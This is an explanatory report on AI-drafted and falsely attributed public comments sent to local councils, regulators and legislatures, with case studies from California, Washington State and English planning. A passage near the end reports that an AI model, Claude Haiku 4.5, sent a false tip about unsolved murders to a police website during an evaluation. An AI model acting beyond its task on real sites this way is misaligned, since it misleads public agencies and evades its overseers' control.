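# Verifying Human Input to Local Councils, School Boards and Regulators in the Age of AI-Written Submissions

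## What does a council or regulator need to know about a submission?

Public input is what people say or send to a government body about a decision it has yet to make or about the records it holds. Town and county councils, school boards and regulators such as air-quality districts gather it partly because the law requires them to and partly because residents know things about a place that officials don't. For most of their history, these bodies had little reason to wonder whether a person had written the letters they received. Now, with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reached the public in late 2022, anybody can generate a fluent letter in seconds, or several thousand different ones in an afternoon.

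A *synthetic submission* is any comment, objection, sign-in, petition, complaint or records request that AI wrote, edited, voiced or sent, whether or not a real person is behind it. The term covers both a resident who has a chatbot tidy up a complaint about the bins and a firm that uses AI to file letters under the names of people who have never heard of it.

Officials think they are seeing many more AI-assisted submissions. Newport City Council in Wales has had a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing", according to Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*. English councils have given a similar account to the Planning Advisory Service (PAS), which supports their planning departments and responded with *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. These are staff impressions, and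 nobody has a reliable count.

### How input arrives, and what the law requires

The most familiar way to comment is to speak at a meeting. The City of Piedmont's *Participate in a City Council meeting* describes an arrangement common in California, in which speakers get three minutes each, or less when many people want to speak, and don't have to give their names. Written comments go into the public record, but nobody reads them aloud. The City of South San Francisco's *Public Comment for City Council Meetings* also describes an online form where residents pick an agenda item, mark a position and type a comment, which goes straight to the meeting software that the council and its staff use. The City of Hayward's (2026) form for a February meeting had three buttons (Oppose, Neutral, Support) and room for 500 characters. This is close to a pro-or-con sign-in, where the comment is almost optional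 and the natural result is a tally of positions.

People can email a submission without filling in a form. Planning objections and responses to consultations on draft plans or rules often arrive by email, and they tend to be longer. A records request is different because the sender is asking for documents, not giving an opinion.

Planning officers read and record objections, records staff answer requests, and some comments go directly to the members who vote. In a small body, the same two or three people may handle all of this. Landres, a planning commissioner in Santa Monica, California, writes in *AI already Is in Your Public Comment* that the commission received more than 250 comments before one study session, many in the last 24 hours.

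Legal duties to consider submissions vary more than the channels for making them. California's Brown Act, which governs the meetings of councils, school boards and other local bodies, guarantees the public a chance to speak but little else. The body need not review papers that a speaker hands in, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *Do Public Comments Have to be Taken into Consideration* (2009). That answer is old, and the Coalition, a free-speech group, warns readers not to treat it as legal advice. The Coalition notes in another answer that a resident cannot compel an official to reply to a question.

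English planning law requires more. Under *Part 6 Determination*, the part of the planning procedure order that deals with decisions, a council must take into account any representation that arrives within 21 days of a notice going up at the site. Where the council has notified a neighbour individually, this duty applies only if the council is satisfied that the reply comes from the owner or occupier. This small identity check does not apply to people who respond to a site, newspaper or website notice. The government's guidance, *Consultation and pre-decision matters*, states that anyone can respond, including national interest groups. Councils may disregard late comments, and the government expects them to decide within 5 to 16 weeks, depending on the type of application.

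English councils have a similar duty towards responses to consultations on their local plans. Quartermain, in *Are we consulting with people?*, a blog post for the Royal Town Planning Institute, traces it to statute and to the Gunning Principles, the courts' test of a fair consultation. US federal agencies have to consider relevant comments on a proposed rule, and courts expect them to answer any comment that raises a significant issue.

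Records requests have the firmest deadline. A UK authority has 20 working days to respond, and the clock restarts if it has to ask what the requester meant, according to *New ICO guidance* (2026) from mySociety, a British charity that runs a public website for such requests. The use of AI to draft a request does not release the authority from answering it, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's records regulator. A flood of submissions therefore does more damage in a records office or planning department than in a council chamber, where the chair can shorten each speaker's time.

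### Effort as a filter

The effort of writing a submission used to give officials some evidence that the issue mattered to the sender. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, makes this point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. He says public engagement relied on "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion", and asks how an official can know what matters to people if AI removes that effort.

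Economists call this signalling. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge one another's messages now that AI may have written them, summarises the theory, which dates to Michael Spence's work in 1973. The more time or trouble a sender puts into a message, or the more reputation they risk on it, the more a reader can believe it. This is why a handwritten apology is more convincing than a text message. A councillor who received forty letters about a bus stop could once infer that roughly forty people had each given up part of an evening to write. One person could have faked all forty, but it would have taken weeks, and the letters would probably have started to sound alike.

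The filter also kept out people the council wanted to hear. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes it as rationing, in which people stay away because the process takes time or seems to need an expert. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, cites a study of 115 California cities in which speakers at hearings were older, whiter, more male and more likely to own a home than the average person in their community. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that a couple in Kent spent hundreds of hours trying to object to a building conversion near their home, then built Objector, an AI tool that drafts objection letters in minutes. Objector's kit of letters, reports, video and speeches now costs £45, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Quartermain sees value in AI giving a resident the confidence to take part for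 the first time, which is hard to dispute. Any proposal to make submitting harder again needs to account for the people it would exclude.

Campaigns have sent form letters for decades, and clerks can group them because they look alike. Landres used AI to find which of the Santa Monica comments departed from the organisers' templates and which adapted a template to the writer's own concerns. This method relies on variation as a sign of individual effort, but a chatbot can vary letters with almost no effort from the sender. The Guildford Society's *The War of the AI Tools?*, from a civic group in Surrey, describes residents who use ChatGPT to produce many objections to one application, each just different enough that planners can't dismiss it as a duplicate. Landres concedes that the technology used to help read the 250 comments could also have written them.

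AI has reduced the time it takes to write a submission more than the time it takes to read one, at least where law or local habit still requires an officer to read each letter. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* reports that one resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently AI-written, against a housing scheme in the English Midlands. They included an error-filled 160-page "report" on a 35-page transport statement. At ten minutes each, 500 emails would occupy one officer for over two working weeks, and the statutory comment period lasts three weeks.

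The loss of the filter matters more where decision-makers count submissions. Longwall notes that planning officers give a point the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do, so for them the harm is mostly extra work. But RICS, the surveyors' professional body, observes that the number of objections carries political weight with councillors even when the letters say little of substance. mySociety expects volume to lose its value as a measure of strength of feeling, especially in disputes like planning, where one side wins only if the other loses and both have a reason to escalate.

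### Six properties of a submission

A costly letter answered several questions at once, and so few people troubled to separate them. They come apart as follows.

- *Humanness*: a living person caused the sending of the submission.
- *Uniqueness*: each person counts once.
- *Attribution*: the name on the submission belongs to the person who sent or authorised it. When it doesn't, the failure is *false attribution*.
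- *Eligibility*: the sender belongs to the group the body means to hear, such as residents, parents or ratepayers.
- *Authorship*: who or what composed the wording. Unlike the others, it has no pass or fail.
- *Endorsement*: the named person knows what the submission says and agrees with it.

Suppose a town council receives a two-line email, signed Margaret Ellis and giving a Mill Road address, that asks it to keep the bus stop on Mill Road because she uses it to get to the clinic. If Ellis sent it from each of her three email accounts, the submissions fail only on uniqueness. If she moved to another county last spring, she is a real person giving her own name and honest opinion, but she is no longer a resident. If a chatbot wrote the email at her request and she read it before sending it, it fails only on human authorship.

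Suppose a neighbour types the email and signs it "Margaret Ellis" without asking her. Attribution and endorsement both fail, even though a living local person wrote the email by hand and sent it once, and Ellis might agree with every word if she saw it. If Ellis instead lets a campaigner on her doorstep put her name to "something about the buses" and never sees the text, she has authorised the email without endorsing it. Humanness can fail almost alone. For example, a program that Ellis set up years ago and forgot might still send the words she wrote back then whenever the bus timetable comes up for review. She still holds the view and lives there, but it is a stretch to say that anyone caused that particular email.

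Six more realistic cases show how the properties combine.

| Case | Humanness | Uniqueness | Attribution | Eligibility | Authorship | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter, knowingly signed | Holds | Holds if the person signs once | Holds | Holds for a resident, though a signature alone can't show it | Campaign organiser | Holds |
| Disabled resident dictating to a chatbot | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Chatbot, from the resident's own points | Holds if the resident checks the result |
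| One resident sending 500 emails | Holds | Fails if the body counts emails | Holds if all carry the resident's own name | Holds | Probably a chatbot | Doubtful, since the resident may not have read them all |
| Stolen name | Usually holds, since somebody ran the operation | Fails if one sender uses many names | Fails | The named person may qualify; the sender may not | The sender or a chatbot | Fails |
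| Outsider posing as a resident | Holds | Holds | Holds if only the address is false | Fails | The outsider or a chatbot | Holds |
| AI agent filing on a standing instruction | Arguable | Holds if it files once per matter | Holds | Depends on where the person lives and what the matter is | AI agent | Fails unless the person reads each filing |

A chatbot may have composed both the disabled resident's letter and the letter sent under a stolen name, so a council that knew for certain who wrote each one still wouldn't know which to trust. Endorsement does separate them, but it is the property hardest to detect from the wording. Longwall describes a rare case where it became visible. Someone objecting to 160 new homes accidentally sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation instead of the finished letter. The objector had raised some concerns and then asked whether there was anything else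 to add. The chatbot suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and cumulative impact, none of which the objector had mentioned. Had only the letter arrived, an officer would have read all of it as the resident's own concerns. The PAS guidelines are meant to address this before submission by having AI platforms prompt users to remove anything they do not understand, but they are voluntary.

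The standing instruction is the hardest case to settle. Planning Magazine mentions a UK service that lets a citizen register an objection to, say, housing projects, then sends the comment to every project under review. When an agent does this, it is possible that no human has looked at either the project or the objection. One could argue that the instruction is itself an endorsement, much as members of a residents' association let its committee speak for them, but a committee is supposed to read the application.

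Public bodies already treat the properties differently, though not under these names. For UK records requests, the ICO's *Can requesters use AI to generate valid FOI requests?* explains that a false name makes a request invalid, but using technology to send many at once does not. A valid request therefore needs attribution but not uniqueness. Elections require uniqueness and eligibility, while ballot secrecy deliberately removes any link between a name and an opinion. Sanchez calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because each voter is registered and each vote counts once, but adds that a yes-or-no vote can't work out noise limits or water sources.

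### The federal categories

US federal practice distinguishes three types of comment, set out in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, published it before ChatGPT was released. Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often as identical or nearly identical letters from an organised campaign. Computer-generated comments get their substance from software rather than from humans. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them. ACUS acknowledges that all three can occur in the same rulemaking.

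ACUS recommends a different procedure for each category: agencies should use software to group duplicates, flag or separately store comments they have identified as computer-generated, and give people a way to report comments that misuse their names. The background study, ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), had already warned that agencies would find it hard to tell computer-generated comments from ordinary ones. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), by the same authors, appeared seven months before ChatGPT and concluded that the phenomenon was no crisis for the regulatory state "at this time". In the largest case it discussed, only about six percent of nearly 22 million comments were unique, so most could still be recognized by their repetition.

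The six properties mainly help where a federal category groups different things together. "Mass" describes a quantity, so it covers both five thousand letters from willing signers and five thousand from one person with a script. Uniqueness and endorsement distinguish the two. "Computer-generated" combines authorship and humanness. Read strictly, it covers both the disabled resident's dictated letter and the output of an unattended bot, so an agency that stored such comments separately would be setting aside a citizen because of how she writes. "Falsely attributed" corresponds to a failure of attribution, but it does not clearly cover someone who ticked a consent box without seeing the text.

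Federal rulemaking has no counterpart to eligibility, which may be the largest gap for local bodies. Any "interested person" may comment on a federal rule, so ACUS had little reason to ask where a commenter lives. But a school board redrawing attendance boundaries wants to know which commenters have children in the schools. Nader Afzalan, a planning academic at Berkeley interviewed by Planning Magazine, wants validation to cover "not just that it's a person, but who you are".

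## What floods of synthetic submissions have happened, and what is proved about them?

The 22 million comments behind the federal advice were submitted in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). About 8.5 million came from a campaign that the largest broadband companies ran and disguised as unpaid public support, and about 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* (2021). Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*,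 an Associated Press report, adds that the industry's fake comments supported repeal, and the commission later repealed the rules.

The student's comments failed on uniqueness because one person filed millions of them, and the industry's failed on endorsement because they presented a company message as the public's views. The evidence for this is about as strong as it gets in such cases, but a state attorney general took four years to establish it, and the figures don't show that the fakes changed any commissioner's vote.

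Where fewer people comment, a much smaller flood can make up the majority. In 2019 the researcher Max Weiss wrote a program that composed 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the US health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a federal comment website. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss reports stopping once the program's comments made up more than half of the total, then formally withdrawing them. Each comment was original, without the search-and-replace repetition that gives away a template. The experiment proves that one person could do this in 2019, but it isn't evidence that anyone was doing it for real.

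### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Its agenda items usually draw a handful of comments. Before a vote in June 2025, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing a single proposal.

The proposal had taken nearly two years to develop. It would have charged manufacturers, distributors and installers a fee on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater, and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that it would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected it 7 to 5.

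The Los Angeles Times used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and district staff confirmed the link. The report appears in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article on a trade website. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. On those figures, about one contact in twenty-five produced a message.

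The volume, the platform and the organiser are established, but AI's role is not. CiviClick advertises "message assistance" that can write custom letters in place of identical ones. The newspaper found it unclear how the campaign had used AI, and the company did not answer the newspaper's repeated requests for comment. District staff found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect but, according to Planning Magazine, never definitively concluded that AI had generated the emails.

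The district's cybersecurity team then wrote to roughly 175 of the people named as senders, asking whether they had sent the email or authorised somebody else to send it. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had and three said they knew nothing about any letter. Those three denials are the only direct evidence of false attribution at South Coast. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were falsely attributed, and people who answer such a message may differ from those who ignore it. The district said it had too few responses to draw a definitive conclusion.

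Even the three denials leave some doubt about what happened. Somebody may have put the three people's names to letters they had never heard of, in which case both attribution and endorsement fail. Or they may have clicked a button in an appeal about energy bills without realising that it would send an email to a regulator, in which case the campaign had some sort of permission and only endorsement fails. The second explanation seems less likely for all three, but the check, as Government Technology describes it, could not tell which was true.

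Klink did not answer questions about who paid. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. Critics emphasize this connection, but the firm has more than 100 clients, and a client list doesn't show which of them, if any, paid for a particular campaign.

The emails probably had some influence on the vote, but nobody has shown that they were decisive. The headline on the republished report says they changed the vote, based on agency insiders' view that they "almost certainly" influenced the board. That view is some evidence, since insiders know the members, and two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But the board was under other pressures. Klink says that almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate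 for governor opposed the rules. Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, had warned the board that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, online or in person, and many of the opponents talked about the cost of upgrading their homes. Some members may have voted no for these reasons and welcomed the emails as cover. The district's spokeswoman could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced anyone.

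### The Bay Area and North Carolina

Evidence of false attribution is somewhat better at a second Californian regulator, the Bay Area Air District, although the flood there is less well documented. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that the Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, used the Speak4 platform to email board members while they deliberated on pollution rules. The newspaper confirmed that at least 10 of the emails carried the names of people who had not consented. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

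These details come from CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, which reprints a press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the South Coast rules. ("Astroturf" describes a paid campaign presented as spontaneous.) Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both air districts' cases. The Sierra Club acknowledges in the release that nobody yet knows who funded the campaigns, how many identities they misused or whether they broke the law. The only reason to think AI wrote the Bay Area emails is that Speak4, like CiviClick, advertises its use of AI. Attribution and endorsement failed for at least ten people, but the rate is unknown because no total for the Bay Area emails was reported with that number. None of the reports links the emails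 to a particular vote.

The North Carolina case adds little to the evidence. Planning Magazine reports that county commissioners there received a run of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline in September 2025 and suspected an organised campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club says the emails came through CiviClick. No resident is on record as denying having sent one, so on present evidence this was an ordinary, legal mass campaign. Whether people wrote the emails themselves is unknown, but the other five properties may all have held. Accounts of AI astroturfing include the case mainly because CiviClick's name is attached to it.

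### The Washington State sign-ins

The Washington State case involves far more submissions but almost no text. Before a legislative committee hearing, anyone can use an online form to sign in "pro" or "con" on the bill. The form asks for a name, address and contact details, and The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) found no apparent check that any of it is accurate. GeekWire reported that the page had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software.

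In February 2026, Washington State legislators were considering a 9.9 percent tax on personal income above $1 million. The sign-in list for a Senate hearing had over 61,000 entries against the bill and about 19,000 for it, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026). The previous Senate record was a little over 45,000 in total. For the House hearing on 24 February, the "con" list passed 115,000.

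Then supporters of the tax began finding their own names on the list of opponents. Senator Victoria Hunt, who had co-sponsored the bill, was listed twice. Derek Kilmer, a former Democratic congressman, and Adam Glickman, a union official whose entry arrived at 4:32 a.m., when he says he was asleep, were also listed. In its statement *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names*, Invest in Washington Now, which campaigned for the tax, counted more than 100 confirmed cases over one weekend. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that April Berg, who chaired the House committee, said nearly 200 people had contacted legislators. This is the firmest evidence of false attribution in any of the recent American cases, because the victims are named, had publicly supported the tax, and had no reason to lie. These counts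 are minimums, since only people who looked for their names could find them.

The counts of duplicates are much larger but are weaker evidence of fraud. Invest in Washington Now counted 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House one, with some names appearing 50 or even 100 times. The Northwest Progressive Institute, another supporter, put the number of fraudulent entries at about 37,000, nearly the sum of those two counts, according to KVI (2026), a talk-radio station's website. Berg, in Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*, spoke of potentially tens of thousands of "fraudulent or duplicate" entries, which combines two different problems. A repeated name might be stolen, but it might also belong to two people called John Smith or to someone who clicked twice. The House speaker, Laurie Jinkins,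 acknowledged that some people had probably signed in on one side and then corrected themselves, according to Citizen Portal's *Legislative leaders say investigation underway after alleged automated sign‑ins* (2026), a machine-written summary of a press conference. Duplicates are a failure of uniqueness, and a clerk with a spreadsheet can remove most of them.

Opponents of the tax also cited sign-in counts. Republican legislators said that just over 100,000 people had signed in "con" with unique email addresses, according to another Citizen Portal summary. Let's Go Washington, the group that led the opposition, said it had verified 101,062 of 115,028 "con" entries in the House and 53,430 of 61,359 in the Senate. KVI does not explain how the group verified them. The unique addresses prove very little, because a form that doesn't check email addresses will accept invented ones.

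The most detailed analysis of the list is a blog post, Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026). The author downloaded all 123,289 records on the eve of the House hearing and kept every distinct name that appeared at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. This left 90,408 names against the tax and 9,112 for it, so the author concluded that fraud could not have produced the ten-to-one margin. The post calls the remaining names "legitimate", which is too strong, because names entered by a script during those hours would also pass the test.

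The same post makes a counter-accusation, that the "pro" list was padded. In five hours before dawn on 20 February, 934 "pro" entries arrived with no repeated names, and only 13.6 percent of those names also appeared in the daytime "pro" list. The author's simulations predicted 86 percent, but they treat the night-time signers as a random draw from everyone who signed in, most of whom did so by day. A real person who signs in once, at 2 a.m., would appear in the daytime list only if they shared a name with a daytime signer. The "con" side's overnight names fail the same test, which suggests the test is flawed. The author concedes that the absence of repeats would be unremarkable if the signers came from a pool of 200,000 to 300,000 distinct names or more, and Washington has about 5.5 million registered voters. The burst is odd, and the author rightly says the public data can't show who was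 behind it, but it is weaker evidence of padding than the post claims.

Still, the margin holds up against most challenges from either side. After subtracting the supporters' own count of House duplicates, the "con" total is still more than 90,000 entries, against fewer than 10,000 on the other side. Confirmed impersonations make up less than 0.2 percent of the list. No one has shown that tens of thousands of distinct names were false, which is what it would take to erase the margin.

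Nor has anyone shown that AI was involved. Heather Weiner, a consultant who spoke for Invest in Washington Now, told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, "If it walks like a bot and quacks like a bot…", citing entries made late at night and in quick succession. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, went further and said the campaign "appears to be" the first driven by an AI-backed system. Washington Senate Republicans rejected the idea in *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*, attributing the turnout to "an effective grassroots call to action". A sign-in consists of a name, contact details and a choice of button, so anyone faking entries could have used a simple script instead of a language model. Workers who solve CAPTCHAs by hand cost $1 to $3 per thousand submissions, by Unmitigated Risk's figures, so even 100,000 false sign-ins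 would have cost only $100 to $300.

The chief clerk of the House, Bernard Dean, opened an inquiry, which legislative leaders said would try to establish whether the misuse was manual, purchased or automated. Dean does not appear to have published an outcome, so whether people made the submissions remains an open question. The form also did not verify eligibility, because it accepted the address each person gave without checking it.

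The governor signed the bill on 30 March despite the sign-ins, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington State Millionaires’ Tax Spared From Voter Referendum* (2026). Unmitigated Risk's *The Signal They Chose to Ignore* quotes Jinkins saying she warns members not to pay much attention to sign-in totals, and Senator Manka Dhingra saying the totals don't decide whether a bill passes. Their side was losing the count, which may be a reason to discount their remarks. The bill with the previous Senate record, a property tax measure, drew almost entirely "con" sign-ins and never got past committee, though nothing shows that the sign-ins were the reason.

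In November, Washington voted on an initiative to repeal the tax, and the repeal's backers conceded defeat, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Washington 'Millionaires Tax' is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails*. OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep 'millionaires tax' after election night returns* (2026) described the result as the first time since 1932 that the state's voters had favoured an income tax. The blogger had argued that for opinion to be anywhere near even, opponents would need to be ten times as motivated to sign in as supporters, and that nobody had offered a mechanism for this, but an organised call to sign in is one. The vote came eight months and an election campaign after the sign-ins, so it doesn't prove what people thought in February. But it does suggest that the list would have misled legislators about public opinion even if every name on it had been real. KUOW had said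 before the hearing that sign-ins are a better guide to how well interest groups can organise than to public opinion.

### Planning objections in England

An English planning case has ended in a criminal conviction. Aldo d'Aponte, the chief executive of a property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to Heaven, a London nightclub, in the names of neighbours who did not exist. According to Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*, he received a 12-month conditional discharge, meaning no further punishment unless he reoffends in that time, and had to pay £85 and a £26 surcharge. Philip Kolvin, a planning lawyer who was looking into the objections for free, had put the letters through an AI-text detector. Police then traced the internet addresses behind them to d'Aponte. The detector raised the suspicion, but the police work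 and the guilty plea proved it.

The letters failed on uniqueness, attribution, eligibility and endorsement, and passed only on humanness. Attribution failed differently in Washington, where Victoria Hunt could look herself up and complain. An invented neighbour cannot complain, so a council would have to notice for itself that nobody of that name lives at the address. Inventing people is therefore safer for a forger, at least wherever nobody checks the electoral roll. Murray does not report that the letters changed any decision about the club. She mentions, citing The Guardian, that police are exploring two more cases of AI-faked objections.

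The largest figure from England is also the least detailed. *Drowning in AI tide*, an article by Peters for a local government magazine, refers to a "confirmed AI-driven campaign" that generated at least 1,588 objections to one Manchester planning application in 2025. Peters does not say who confirmed it, what happened to the application or whether 1,588 different people submitted the letters. The last omission matters most. If each person asked a tool for a letter and read it, this was a form-letter campaign with better prose, but if a handful of people produced all the letters, it resembled Weiss's experiment, except that the letters were not withdrawn.

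Nobody has alleged that the Midlands resident sent the 500 emails under a false name, and Longwall's view that AI wrote them is a judgement based on their style.

A planning inspector reached a similar judgement in a costs ruling after an appeal in Wiltshire, writing that an objector had probably used AI without declaring it, Longwall reports. The inspector pointed to the document's length, its heavy citation of case law, and layout and phrasing "very different to anything I have encountered before". As far as the inspector knew, the objector was not a planning professional, and the inspector couldn't see how they would have produced something that would tax an experienced consultant. Apparent effort, which once suggested that an objector cared, here aroused suspicion. The inspector said only "probably", and the objector may well have believed every word.

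Several businesses now sell help with planning objections. Besides the Kent couple's Objector, Longwall mentions specialist websites that write objection letters for a modest fee, and residents who swap prompts in Facebook groups. Peters adds that a resident can now use AI to scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to all of them. None of this is fraud, though it is doubtful that someone who objects to every notice endorses each objection.

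### Complaints, records requests and schools

For complaints and records requests, the evidence is mostly of a general rise, with AI as the likely cause. Telford & Wrekin Council received 1,338 records requests in its latest year, an increase of 6 percent, and its response rate dipped. The London borough of Merton reported a 7 percent rise. Peters gives both figures in an article about councils "drowning", but 6 percent in Telford is about 75 extra requests a year. A small records team would certainly notice that, especially if the requests are also longer. The rise is smaller than the floods in the planning cases, and some of it might have happened without AI. The ICO says only that AI use "may explain" the increase that many authorities saw in 2025. England's Local Government Ombudsman, who hears complaints against councils, refers to growing numbers of complaints "that may well have made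 use of AI".

No one in these accounts alleges that names were stolen. The senders appear to be real residents with real grievances, and the only question is whether they wrote the submissions themselves. The Ombudsman thinks AI can help people who struggle to put a complaint into words.

The only mention of schools comes from Deborah Evans, chief executive of the professional body Lawyers in Local Government. She lists education, along with adult social care, housing and planning, among the fields where its members increasingly notice AI. She gives no example, so it isn't clear whether she means complaints about schools, appeals over places or something else.

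### A synthetic voice and a false tip

A single submission can do damage where speaking time is limited. Austin City Council in Texas sets aside ten slots of up to three minutes for public comment at each meeting. Government Technology's *Austin Responds to Inflammatory AI-Generated Public Comment* describes a meeting where an AI-generated comment with racist content took one of them. The comment ended by identifying itself as AI, and no other case has this proof of authorship. Councilmember Zohaib Qadri pointed out that the next one might not identify itself. Officials did not know who was responsible, so they could not say whether the sender lived in Austin or meant what the voice said. The article does not link the comment to any vote. The city said it would look for ways to protect its registration process but would not screen what speakers planned to say.

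In each of these cases, a person presumably acted for a purpose, even if nobody has found out who. But nobody meant to send a tip that reached the Philadelphia police in July 2026. In October, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. During one evaluation set up by Anthropic staff, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. Humanness and endorsement therefore both failed without any intent to deceive. The tip went into spam and probably had little effect on investigators. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

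## When may a public body disregard a comment or require a name?

The argument against disregarding a comment because AI may have written it is that officials consult the public in order to decide well. They should therefore consider a submission's reasons, and a good reason is good whoever wrote it. Suppose an objector to a housing scheme notices that the developer counted traffic during the school holidays. A planning officer can look up the dates. If the objector is right, the survey is misleading and the roads will be busier in term time than it suggests, whether the point came from a retired engineer, a rival developer or an unsupervised program.

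US rulemaking law comes fairly close to this view. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot*, note that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, doesn't require an agency to consider how many comments it receives. The act focuses more on the distinct arguments in them. Both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, and they think a large number of comments can hide the few that would help improve a rule.

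The argument works when an official can check a reason without trusting the person who gave it, but much of what local bodies receive can't be checked that way.

### Headcounts, testimony and staff time

Some people comment mainly to be counted, and a total is easy to fake without writing anything. Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, used to let anyone who attached a file to a comment enter how many people the file represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a change to federal grant rules when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the option on 4 September 2026.

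Even when every comment is genuine, the total mostly reflects how well groups organise people to comment. Marcum and Paine analysed 19.77 million published comments on about 62,000 federal rulemakings. The average number of comments per year rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, which they attribute to a small number of proposals that draw very large, mobilised responses.

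Still, the number of people affected can strengthen a reason. Forty people who would lose their only way of getting to the clinic make a stronger case for a bus stop than one person does. An official who relies on that number needs to know that the letters come from forty different people who live nearby and agree with their contents. The official doesn't need to know whether they wrote the letters themselves, because using a chatbot doesn't change how many people depend on the stop.

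When a comment reports personal experience, its weight depends on the person behind it. Margaret Ellis's email about the Mill Road bus stop contains no argument that an officer could test, so it carries weight only if she exists and takes the bus to the clinic. It also matters that she endorsed the text, because a chatbot that drafts the email may add an experience she never had. But a body can sometimes turn testimony into something it can check, for example by asking the bus operator for passenger numbers. An unsigned email about mould in a rented flat isn't proof, but it is useful because it gives an inspector an address to visit.

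The argument from reasons is weakest on staff time, because it leaves out the time that reading takes. According to *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, one motivated person might file dozens of records requests in a year and a well-funded group hundreds, while an AI agent could file thousands in an afternoon. Staff have to search, redact and reply to each one by a deadline, so even if every request were reasonable, together they could stop the office from answering anybody.

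The harm here comes from volume, though, and one person typing by hand can cause a smaller version of it. That supports a limit on how much any one sender can demand, rather than a rule about who composed the wording, which would catch the disabled resident's one dictated letter and miss a person who typed 300. AI text may deserve less trust page for page, and the error-filled "report" from the Midlands is a fair example, but that is a good reason to check the citations first. An officer who finds three invented court cases can stop reading for that reason, without having to settle who invented them.

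Balla et al. (2022) found no crisis in federal rulemaking, a conclusion that suits a system built to weigh arguments. They reported that nobody had found that mass, computer-generated or falsely attributed comments violated federal law. They did not think such comments generally undermined the integrity of rulemaking, and they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. They still wanted agencies to adopt simple and more technical measures to limit the bad effects, and they expected the same technology to help officials make sense of the comments they receive.

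This is less reassuring for a council of seven part-time members who look at how many comments they receive. ACUS, which commissioned the study, has returned to the subject even for federal agencies. In April 2026 it advertised for consultants on how agencies process public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it asked the public for views on the same subject.

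### California's SB 1159

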